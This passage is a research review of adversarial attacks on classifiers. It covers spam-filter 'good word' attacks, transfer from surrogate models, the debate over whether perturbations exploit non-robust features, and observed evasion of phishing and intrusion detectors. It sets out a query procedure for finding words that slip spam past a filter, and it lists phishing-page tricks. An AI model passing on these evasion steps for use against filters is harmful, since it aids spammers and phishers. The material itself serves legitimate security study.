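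Without any feedback from the filter, the choice of words matters enormously:

- Random dictionary words were worse than useless. Spammers had used them so often that they made a message look more like spam.
- The most common words in public collections of English helped, but the spammer would have to add between 845 and 2,110 of them.
- Words that were much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam worked far better. With the best collection, 112 were enough for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the maximum entropy filter.

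The last method requires only public data. The spam came from an online archive, and the collection that worked best against naive Bayes consisted of Reuters news articles from 1987. These articles resembled legitimate email closely enough to help spam get past a filter trained in 2004.

A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better by testing words:

1. Take a message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. Turn the first into the second word by word until the filter blocks it. The result is a message that only just counts as spam.
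2. Add a dictionary word to this message and send it. If the filter now accepts the message, the word is a good one.
3. Repeat with other words until the list is long enough.

This procedure finds good words but doesn't rank them. A longer version also collects words that make mail look like spam and uses them to test how strong each good word is. If a message gets through with both a good word and a strongly spam-like word added, the good word must outweigh the spam-like one. Both versions need only the filter's decision, not its score.

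| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best public collection | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Good words in the order found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

All the attacks in the table get half of the blocked spam through, but queries let the attacker do it with fewer added words. They help more against the maximum entropy filter, which blocks spam more accurately than naive Bayes but gives some words very large weights. About 4,000 queries reduce the number of added words by 129 for the maximum entropy filter, and 3,000 reduce it by 53 for naive Bayes.

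Whether the saving is worth the test messages it requires depends on the spammer's business. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but say even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The list also becomes less useful as the filter learns from new spam, so the spammer may have to send more test messages to rebuild it.

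The figures without feedback, however, assume that the spammer happens to pick the best word collection for the filter. The collection that worked best against one filter was the worst against the other. Reuters articles, the best choice against naive Bayes, would take 735 words to get past the maximum entropy filter. Messages from the discussion network Usenet worked best against the maximum entropy filter, but the spammer would need 257 words from them to get past naive Bayes. A spammer who can't query the filter doesn't know which collection to use. Sending a few messages with words from each could show which works better, so a few queries can be very useful to someone who already has good data.

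*Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, studies the general problem of learning enough about a classifier to attack it, without assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge. It gives efficient methods for doing this with linear classifiers.

### What public data reveal and private data hide

Anyone with a naive Bayes filter's training messages and settings could calculate its weights exactly. The frequency comparison that needed only 112 words is a rough version of the same calculation, made with messages from another source. Training data do not determine a neural network's weights as directly, but an attacker can use them to train a surrogate or look for suspicious correlations before interacting with the target.

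Keeping the training data private doesn't necessarily hide the correlations in them. Cylance trained its model on about a billion files, according to Vice, and no outsider had that collection. But an attacker can guess from the product's purpose that any large collection of harmless programs will include popular games, and that customers would soon complain if the product blocked them. The Hotmail messages were also private, but old news articles were an adequate substitute.

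Keeping data private hides correlations that come from how a particular dataset was collected. An outsider would not guess from a horse classifier's purpose that a certain photographer's tag predicts the label "horse", or from a chest X-ray model's purpose that the position of a metal token matters. They would need to see the images or know the habits of the people who made them.

Personal data can be harder still to guess. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal for spam filters to give more weight to words in the user's own vocabulary that an attacker is unlikely to guess. Common words would count as neutral. A name that appears daily in one person's mail might be strong evidence that a message to that person is legitimate, but useless to a spammer writing to millions. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users because each user had labelled too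 few messages for a personal one, so their figures may overstate how well public word lists would work against personal filters.

### When the attacker's data differ from the target's

An attacker who collects their own data can miss a correlation that the target has learned. Suppose the target links a logo with class A. The attacker will discard the logo if it is equally common in every class in their pictures, and will never consider it if it doesn't appear in them at all. Queries to the target can reveal the link in the first case, provided the attacker tests the logo anyway, but not in the second, because the attacker has no logo to test.

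Researchers have measured the effects of such mismatches mainly for perturbations. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) describe meeting this problem when they tried to test large technology companies' commercial models. They needed a surrogate, but had "no clue about the victim's dataset" and didn't know the target's architecture or what share of its training data belonged to each class.

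To study the three unknowns separately, they built classifiers for three pairs of classes: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each pair, they collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing. They also varied the architecture and the class balance, from 50/50 to 20/80, which produced 72 models. They then made perturbations on each model and tested them on all the models for the same task.

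Architecture mattered most for transfer. Attacks transferred much better when the surrogate and the target shared an architecture, even if their pictures came from different search engines, and most nearly failed when the architectures differed. In those cases, crude changes that used no model, such as covering part of the picture with a black square, more often did better than computed perturbations.

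When one class made up only 20% of the target's training data, it was easy to make the target misclassify a picture of that class as the common one, regardless of the class balance in the surrogate's data, but the reverse error was very hard to produce. This could favour attackers in security, where malicious examples are often the rare class and the attacker wants them classified as ordinary.

The evidence about the source of the data is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared perturbations transferred from a Bing surrogate to a Google target with perturbations transferred the other way, and concluded from the difference that the source affects transfer. But the surrogate and target used different sources in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how much a mismatch reduces transfer. Bing and Google also return similar pictures of cats, while public web images could differ far more from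 a hospital's private scans.

Correlation attacks are probably more sensitive than perturbations to differences in training data between the surrogate and the target, and less sensitive to differences in architecture. An artefact works because the target learned an association from its training data, and models with different architectures can learn the same association from similar data. This would explain why artefacts transferred well between vision-language models, all trained on large collections of web images. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by searching for artefacts on a surrogate trained on web images and trying them on a target trained on a private collection.

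## Are adversarial perturbations a kind of spurious correlation?

An attacker who pastes a logo onto a picture exploits an association that the model learned from its training data. According to Premise 3, adversarial perturbations instead exploit a flaw in the mechanics of the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that perturbations also exploit what the model learned from its data, by changing patterns that predict the label. A classifier uses these patterns in the same way it uses features that people recognize, such as a tail or ears.

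### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0.

E stands for the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if it still tends to match the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget ε:

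E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

In the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and weights of +0.01 or −0.01, the total can serve as the feature. If the total is +1 for every car and −1 for every other picture, y · f(x) is always 1. An attacker who changes each input by 0.02 can shift the total by 2, which lowers y · f(x) to −1, so the feature points to the wrong class. With a budget of 0.005, the attacker could shift the total by only 0.5, and the same feature would count as robust.

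Neither definition mentions what the label means. A bold watermark is robust, because a small change can neither erase it nor paint it in, yet it is spurious. The two distinctions therefore cut across each other, as these invented examples for the class "horse" illustrate:

| | Robust | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The outline of the animal | The fine grain of its coat |
| Spurious | A photographer's tag | Faint marks left by one camera's compression |

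Strictly, a perturbation exploits a spurious correlation only if the feature it changes predicts the label in the data but is irrelevant to what the label means. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues address only the first condition. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon address the second in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). They distinguish non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones from those that respond to artefacts of the dataset and are independent of robust ones. A feature can be relevant to the label even if people can't see it, as when a model recognises horses by the grain of their coats.

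### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train a classifier on the ordinary training pictures.
2. For each picture, choose a wrong class and compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier give that answer.
3. Relabel the picture with the wrong class. A person now sees, for example, a cat labelled "deer".
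4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment in two versions. In one they chose each wrong class at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every cat was relabeled as a deer. They repeated both on ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
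|---|---|---|
| Original, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, the visible animal is unrelated to the new label, so the classifier must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unmodified photographs. The fixed version is a harder test because a classifier that relied on the visible animal would label real cats "deer" and score close to zero.

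In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) describe what would happen if perturbations were mere quirks of the first classifier, such as a reliance on some pattern unrelated to the class of a natural photograph. An attacker could exploit that pattern, but a second classifier trained to look for it would be no more accurate on natural photographs.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the second classifier could also learn from robust features. A perturbation towards "cat" may add a faint trace of one, such as a cat's ear. Goh attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version to robust features.

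Engstrom and colleagues accept this and explain why it can't account for the fixed version. Take a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can shift by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them at first, but shifting it 0.1 towards each new label creates a weak, consistent link that a model can learn. If every cat is instead labelled "dog", the attack only lowers the feature from +1 to 0.9. A model that learned from this feature would link positive values with dogs and misclassify ordinary test pictures. The 43.7% from the fixed version is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the random version, although it is lower.

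Later papers have replicated both results. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports above-chance scores for the random version on each of five medical image datasets. The new classifier scored 59% on tissue samples, against 11% for guessing, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, against 50%. Leakage may explain part of these medical scores, since the experiments used only random labels.

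If the argument is right, perturbations transfer between models because models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. A perturbation that reverses those features in one model will then often reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five architectures. The better an architecture learned from the fixed-rule pictures, the more often the original model's perturbations fooled an ordinary classifier with that architecture.

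### Perturbations that teach a new model nothing

Some perturbations do behave like quirks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make them. An ordinary attack that turns "dog" into "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and so it carries a feature of planes. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten further networks on the same data and searched for a change that fools the target network f while the other networks fᵢ keep giving the correct label y:

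minimise L(f, x + δ, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

where t is the wrong class. With ε = 8/255, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on clean photographs after training on the relabelled pictures (fixed rule) | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The perturbations almost never fooled the new network, even though it had the same architecture and training data as the target and differed only in its random starting weights. A new model trained on the perturbed images could learn only to associate the visible animal with its wrong label.

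A second demonstration removes non-robust features from the data. Nakkiran generated entirely black or entirely white images with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. Since the shades lie at −1 and +1, a sensible classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost all test images, because it had bent the boundary between the classes to fit the wrong labels. Stopping the training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

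Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argue that fixing the bugs will not be enough, because models will still rely on features that a small change can reverse. They also take Nakkiran's table as support, because the perturbations that do not transfer between models are also the ones from which models learn nothing useful in training. This is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

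Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural pictures, for instance the same feature plus a term that is zero on natural pictures but changes sharply when a picture changes slightly. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definitions are looser than their experiment. If the perturbations affected only the useless added term, the robust part would still tie each picture to its original class, and a model trained under the fixed rule would learn the wrong labels. The model didn't, so the perturbations must have changed something that predicts the class by itself.

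Which sort do ordinary attacks produce? Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights, and measured how far a perturbation changed the copies' average output. On their scale, 1 means as large a difference as between two real pictures from the two classes, and values near 0 mean that the perturbation affects only the network it was made on. They call perturbations of this second sort adversarial bugs. The share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell steeply with the budget:

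| Budget | Share scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At 8/255, a common perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, almost every successful perturbation also affected the copies. Perturbations designed not to affect the copies, the bugs, were fragile. When the pictures were slightly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured, about 86% of those with bugs went back to the correct label, while 95% of those with ordinary perturbations kept the wrong one. Because all the copies share an architecture, the measure would misclassify a flaw in the architecture as a feature of the data.

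These findings also affect what access an attacker needs. An adversarial bug is specific to one set of weights, so an attacker has to find it on the target itself, from the weights or through queries. A transfer attack instead depends on what the surrogate and the target have in common. When they share a feature learned from the data, a transferred perturbation works for much the same reason as a transferred logo.

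### Shortcuts tied to one way of learning

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features predict labels but argue that this does not make them real, since a meaningless backdoor trigger also predicts a label. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under any method of learning, including methods that don't use labels.

Researchers built two training sets, one containing only the robust features of a classifier trained on labelled data and the other only its non-robust features. They trained four kinds of model on each set: one learned from labels, one matched altered copies of the same picture, one filled in hidden patches and one removed added noise. They then tested how well a simple classifier could sort pictures using what each model had learned, and divided its score by the score obtained after training on ordinary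 pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four relative scores was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although the model that learned from labels still scored 0.645 with non-robust features.

Perturbations followed the same pattern, transferring well between different architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful only within one training method.

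"Shortcut" is also a common word for a model's reliance on a spurious feature. If Li and colleagues are right, non-robust features help to predict labels and do little else, so they resemble watermarks more closely than Ilyas and colleagues suggested. This objection weakens the idea that such a feature is part of what makes a cat a cat, but not the claim that matters for premise 3, which is that perturbations can exploit a correlation between patterns and labels.

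Li and colleagues also question how much the data are to blame for models' vulnerability to perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on pictures stripped of non-robust features yields a fairly robust model, which suggests that the data, rather than the training method, cause the vulnerability. Li and colleagues attacked such models with the stronger AutoAttack and found little robustness, so they think the model must be partly responsible. Crawford and colleagues also found little robustness. At ε = 8/255, their model kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly to withstand perturbations.

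They explain it differently, however. Most of the successful perturbations also changed the outputs of separately trained copies, so the weakness was not a bug in one network. Non-robust features had reappeared because a robust feature often consists of many non-robust ones, and a model trained in the ordinary way may learn those instead. On this explanation, a dataset doesn't determine which features a model will use, even if it was edited for that purpose.

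### Interference between stored features

A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with a few hundred dimensions may have to represent thousands of features, so it gives them directions that are not all at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

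Suppose the "horse" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who activates each of them by 0.2 adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to "horse" through each one, or 50 × 0.02 = 1 in total. Natural pictures rarely activate so many of these features together, so the network does well on them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and training them to withstand attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, they found indirect signs that such training has the same effect. They could not change superposition in ResNet-18, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability in real networks. They see the relabelling experiment as compatible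 with their account because, in their view, perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, which a new model can learn from.

Correlations in the data can also affect adversarial perturbations by shaping how a network arranges its features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on an artificial task in which every input counts as evidence for one class and the class with the most evidence is correct. They varied which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of perturbations transferred between them. When inputs were coupled in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.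 When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, superposition was unnecessary, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

Every input in that task counts towards the label by definition, so none is spurious. The networks were still vulnerable, and correlations in the data determined which perturbations worked. A perturbation can therefore depend on the training data without exploiting a spurious correlation with the label.

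It is unclear how far this extends to ordinary classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class directions to predict how a perturbation would affect the scores of classes not involved in the attack. When they compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.89. With ten dimensions, and so no forced compression, it was 0.16, though strong regularisation, which limits the size of the weights, could raise it to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

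*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In toy networks with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training against perturbations made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to pack in. However, Elimadi had labelled the weak features non-robust in advance, and the permitted perturbation was large enough to swamp them, at several times the highest value a weak feature could take. The networks also reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying them. The result therefore illustrates a possible mechanism but is weak evidence about which features a real classifier drops.

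*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains adversarial examples without referring to features. It attributes them to the high dimensionality of the set of images that a network perceives as one class. If that is the whole cause, adversarial perturbations resemble watermarks only superficially.

### Where each kind of pattern stops working

Non-robust and spurious features can be separated only roughly by how they generalise and whether people can recognise them. Non-robust features tend to predict the label on fresh data from the same source and to be invisible to people, while spurious features tend to fail when the source changes and can usually be named.

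Spurious features also hold on fresh data from the same source, like the metal token in chest X-rays from the original three hospitals.

Non-robust features do badly when the images change. On the tissue samples, Mouton and colleagues' ordinary classifier fell from 88.6% accuracy to 24.9% when they applied changes such as blurring, noise and compression. A classifier trained to withstand perturbations, which relies mainly on robust features, started lower, at 76.1%, and fell only to 45.8%. But blurring destroys a fine pattern, whatever the pattern is linked to. The metal token would fail differently, because at another hospital it would still be visible but its position would mean something else. Artificial corruptions can't show whether non-robust features can also fail in this second way.

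Adversarial patterns can be more or less visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images tested, they picked the computer's label more often than they would have by chance. People can apparently sense some of what the machine responds to when they know to look for it, though choosing from a list of labels is much easier than describing the pattern.

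A sharper difference is how much a pattern depends on the rest of the picture. A logo that makes a classifier label a car as a horse is useful only if it works on many pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined fine detail in 2,140 unaltered ImageNet pictures, about 4% of the test set, that an ordinary classifier got wrong and a robustly trained one got right. Removing the finest detail corrected 31.8% of the ordinary classifier's errors, so the fine detail had been misleading it in those pictures. But when the researchers moved the fine detail onto other pictures, the wrong label went with it in only 0.17% of cases.

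### Attacks that fit neither description

Text supplies a clear hybrid. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to search for short sequences of words that cause an error when added to any input. Some of their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made these models answer "contradiction" for almost every pair where the sentence did follow. The researchers traced this to the dataset, whose writers had often used such words when asked to invent a contradiction. A gradient search had thus found a spurious feature that anyone could have found by counting words. (Even here the label is not entirely independent of the cue, since negation is one way to contradict somebody.)

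The triggers in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* are harder to classify. They also worked on networks they had not been fitted to, so they probably don't depend on a quirk of one network's weights. But ordinary adversarial perturbations transfer too, and we can't tell from transfer alone what in the images makes the triggers work.

Other attacks are found by optimisation but can then be carried out by hand. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used the target's gradients to adjust the internal representation of an image generator instead of the pixels. The resulting patches had recognisable content, which suggested what the classifier associated with the wrong class. The researchers could then cause the same error by pasting in a natural picture of that kind, so they had discovered an association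 between a visible object and a class. They needed the model's internals to discover the attack, but someone repeating it only needs to paste in a picture, physically or digitally.

### Tests for sorting an attack

These cases show that neither the use of gradients nor the smallness of the change settles what an attack exploits. Four tests do better:

| Attack | Predictable from the data alone | Works on a model retrained on similar data | One change works on many inputs | A person can describe it |
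|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo or source tag | Yes, as a candidate | If the model takes up the link again | Yes | Yes |
| "Nobody" as a trigger | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Universal image perturbation | No | Often | Yes | No |
| Ordinary perturbation | No | Often | Rarely | Hardly |
| Nakkiran's perturbation | No | Almost never | Made for one image | No |

Predicting an attack from the data alone is the strongest evidence that it exploits a learned correlation, because no model's quirks can have influenced the prediction. Mandal and colleagues did this with signals they extracted from ImageNet's statistics. Failing to predict an attack this way is weaker evidence against a learned correlation, since a regularity may be present in the data but too complicated for anyone to find without training a network.

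Retraining is most informative when done twice, first on the same data from a new random start. If an attack fails on this new network, it was an adversarial bug. If the attack still works, the next step is to retrain on data without the suspected link, such as horse pictures with the tags removed. If it then fails, it depended on the link. Otherwise, it depends on a core feature, another correlation or something the networks share for reasons unrelated to the data. This second step is difficult for an ordinary perturbation because nobody knows which pattern to remove.

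By these tests, "fundamentally different" is fair for Nakkiran's perturbations but too strong for ordinary ones. At the usual budgets, ordinary perturbations mostly change patterns that other models have also learned, and the relabelling experiment is good evidence that some of those patterns predict the label. The evidence doesn't show that the patterns are spurious correlations, since many may be features of the object itself, such as the texture of a horse's coat. The causes overlap, so the first half of premise 3 is too simple.

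Universal image perturbations work on many inputs but are computed from gradients, so whether a change works on many inputs is weak evidence of what causes the errors. It is better evidence of how much work the attack takes. Being able to describe the change matters most to the defender. A defender who knows that "nobody" or a source tag causes the error can count how often it occurs with each label, remove it from the training data and test the model again. If the change is a faint pattern spread over 100,000 pixel values, the defender has no word or tag to search for.

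## Attacks observed against deployed systems

Researchers carried out almost all of the attacks described so far. The main exception is spammers' use of good words. Researchers choose attacks that help answer a research question, while criminals want the easiest method that works and may not need to fool the model at all. The threat models in research papers may therefore not describe real attackers.

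The literature gives little direct evidence about attacks on deployed systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real systems. Images were the test data in 63% of them, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are known to be active. The researchers therefore added their own case studies, including a commercial phishing detector, a hacking contest and Facebook's defences against spam.

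### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to collect passwords. The detector in the first case study examines a screenshot of each page with several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare the page with others and look for input forms. It outputs a confidence score for whether the page is phishing and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Phishers cannot see this score. To learn anything, they would have to subscribe to the product, visit their own page and wait to see whether it ended up on a blocklist.

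Apruzzese and colleagues took the 40 website domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector had been uncertain about 9,174 pages that month. Two of the researchers independently checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 or so pages they checked were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo or a site kept changing its background.

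Grouped by their likely effect on the detector, the tricks on the 100 pages were:

| Likely effect | Tricks, with the number of pages |
|---|---|
| Software misreads the text | Blurred logo (23), cropping (20), stretched logo (11), masking (3) |
| The company's name or logo is missing or different | Restyled name (25), no name (16), no logo (13), different logo (12) |
| The layout is confusing | Multiple forms or images (10), background patterns (8) |
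| Login words are hard to recognise | Disguised "log in" and similar words (6) |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several tricks. Most of the tricks require only basic image editing, and phishers have used some of them against text-recognition software for decades.

The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks with some success, but weaker evidence that they use only simple tricks. The researchers chose the pages by eye, so they could have missed well-made perturbations, which are too faint to see. They also looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about. If an attack had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, that page would not have been sent to an analyst, and the study would have missed it.

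Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely hard to tell whether an attacker computed the changes to a suspicious page or made an educated guess, and that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They argue that because simple tricks work, a phisher has little reason to put effort into computing changes.

### Whether the phishers' tricks are correlation attacks

Disguising the login words comes closest of these tricks to changing a spurious feature. The word "password" may help a detector recognise a phishing page, but attackers can collect passwords just as well with a form labelled "Passwrd".

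Removing the logo is harder to categorize as an attack. The detector uses the logo to identify which company a page imitates, and imitation is part of what makes a page phishing. A page without the logo is a poorer imitation, so the attacker has weakened a core feature. The altered page may fool the detector, but it may also fool fewer people.

Blurring, cropping and stretching mostly exploit weaknesses in the software that extracts text from the screenshot. Even if the detector has learned a sound link between a company's name and phishing, the link is useless when the software misreads the name. The 4,500 rejected pages instead confused the detector through distribution shift, whether or not anyone intended it.

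None of the tricks in the phishing study clearly adds a feature that the detector associates with harmless pages, the way spammers add good words and the Cylance researchers added strings from a game. The study therefore supports the claim that attackers prefer methods that take little effort, but not the narrower claim that they prefer to exploit spurious correlations.

### Queries and human effort

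Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. Apruzzese and colleagues used data from a 2021 contest to show how misleading this can be. Contestants received the code of ten phishing pages and had to change it so that seven detectors each gave a phishing probability below 0.1, without changing how the pages looked. They could submit any page and see the probabilities, which is much better access than a phisher usually has. The organisers ranked contestants by successful evasions, then by fewest queries.

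Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages:

| Place | Queries | Known effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Method not published |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The two winners used 47% fewer queries than the third-placed contestant, but they took 84 person-days (42 days each), seven times that contestant's 12. That ratio overstates the difference in work, since the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. Still, they needed a great deal of expertise in web pages to succeed with so few queries.

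The winners had first planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries. They switched to making careful changes by hand when they saw that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries. The contest's rules penalized queries but not time. For a phisher who can query a detector freely, the fourth team's method may well take the least effort.

The same problem affects comparisons between perturbations and correlation attacks. A script can make all of the millions of model calls that the search for artefacts takes, whereas a person has to think of a game whose text an antivirus product might treat as a sign that a file is safe, even though this takes no model calls.

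### Spam on Facebook

A query is also less useful when the attacker can't tell what caused the response. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, and a spammer must get past all of them:

1. Automation: is a script or bot performing the action?
2. Access: did the user get permission to post legitimately, or is the account fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like an ordinary user's, for example in how fast it acts and whom it contacts?
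4. Application: is the content itself forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

The image classifiers that researchers usually attack belong to the fourth layer. The first layer is designed to stop anyone who sends many requests in a short time, as most query attacks do.

A spammer whose post is blocked usually doesn't know which layer blocked it. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may face a lower limit on its activity. A separate component then chooses whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times.

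Label-only attacks assume that the answer to a query depends on the input. Suppose a spammer adds noise to a forbidden picture and Facebook blocks it because the account looks fake. The spammer can't tell from the block whether the noise fooled the classifier. A spammer testing logos would have the same problem, so a correlation attack has no advantage at the discovery stage. An attacker who already knows a change that fools the classifier doesn't need feedback from it, but still has to get past the other defenses.

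### What access outsiders have

Facebook is unusually large, so its defences may not be typical. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about the access outsiders have to their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, which is the access needed for white-box evasion. Another 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs but not obtain the model.

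The survey also asked how many queries outsiders could make. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the smallest number of queries needed in each of 11 papers on evasion without the weights:

| Queries available | Share of respondents | Papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
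| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Most of the papers had reduced their attacks to a few hundred queries, but few systems have a query limit in that range. An outsider can usually make either almost no queries, in which case even an efficient attack may need too many, or as many as they like, in which case saving queries matters little.

Training data were harder to obtain than query access. Only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could access their training data, so a correlation attacker will usually have to guess what is in the data or collect a substitute. But 48.1% said they start from someone else's model and train it further. If that model is public, an attacker can also download it and use it as a surrogate for either kind of attack.

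These figures describe what respondents believed about their own systems, which nobody tested. They may also understate the risk from criminals, because the survey counted a company's clients separately from outsiders, and a criminal who buys the product is a client.

### Network intrusion detection

Attackers have even less access to network intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network's traffic for signs of an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviews evasion attacks published since 2022 and what each would require outside a laboratory. These systems send their alerts to the network's managers, so an outsider can submit traffic but not see the result.

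The attacker also doesn't control the classifier's input directly. They can change the packets of data they send, but the system converts these into features, such as the length of a connection and the average gap between packets, and outsiders don't know which features it uses. Some features depend on each other, so an attacker can't, for example, make a connection longer while shortening all its gaps. Others depend on how the target replies. If the attacker changes a packet's header carelessly, the receiving computer will discard the packet, and changes to the content may make the attack harmless.

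Some papers assume that the attacker has broken into the system and can see its outputs. elShehaby and Matrawy object that such an attacker could use trial and error instead of estimating gradients. They consider three approaches potentially practical: making random changes, inferring the system's response from indirect signs, and training a surrogate on up-to-date information about the target's data. Random changes require no knowledge of the model but work inconsistently. The surrogate may soon be out of date, since elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments indicate that regular retraining on new traffic can make gradient attacks less effective.

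A second paper by elShehaby and Matrawy, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), nevertheless tests their own design against an attacker with full access to the model. They call this threat model "intentionally generous" and use it as a worst case. They also cite Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade intrusion detection. But the original finding concerns phishing pages, and the researchers could not completely rule out the use of gradients.

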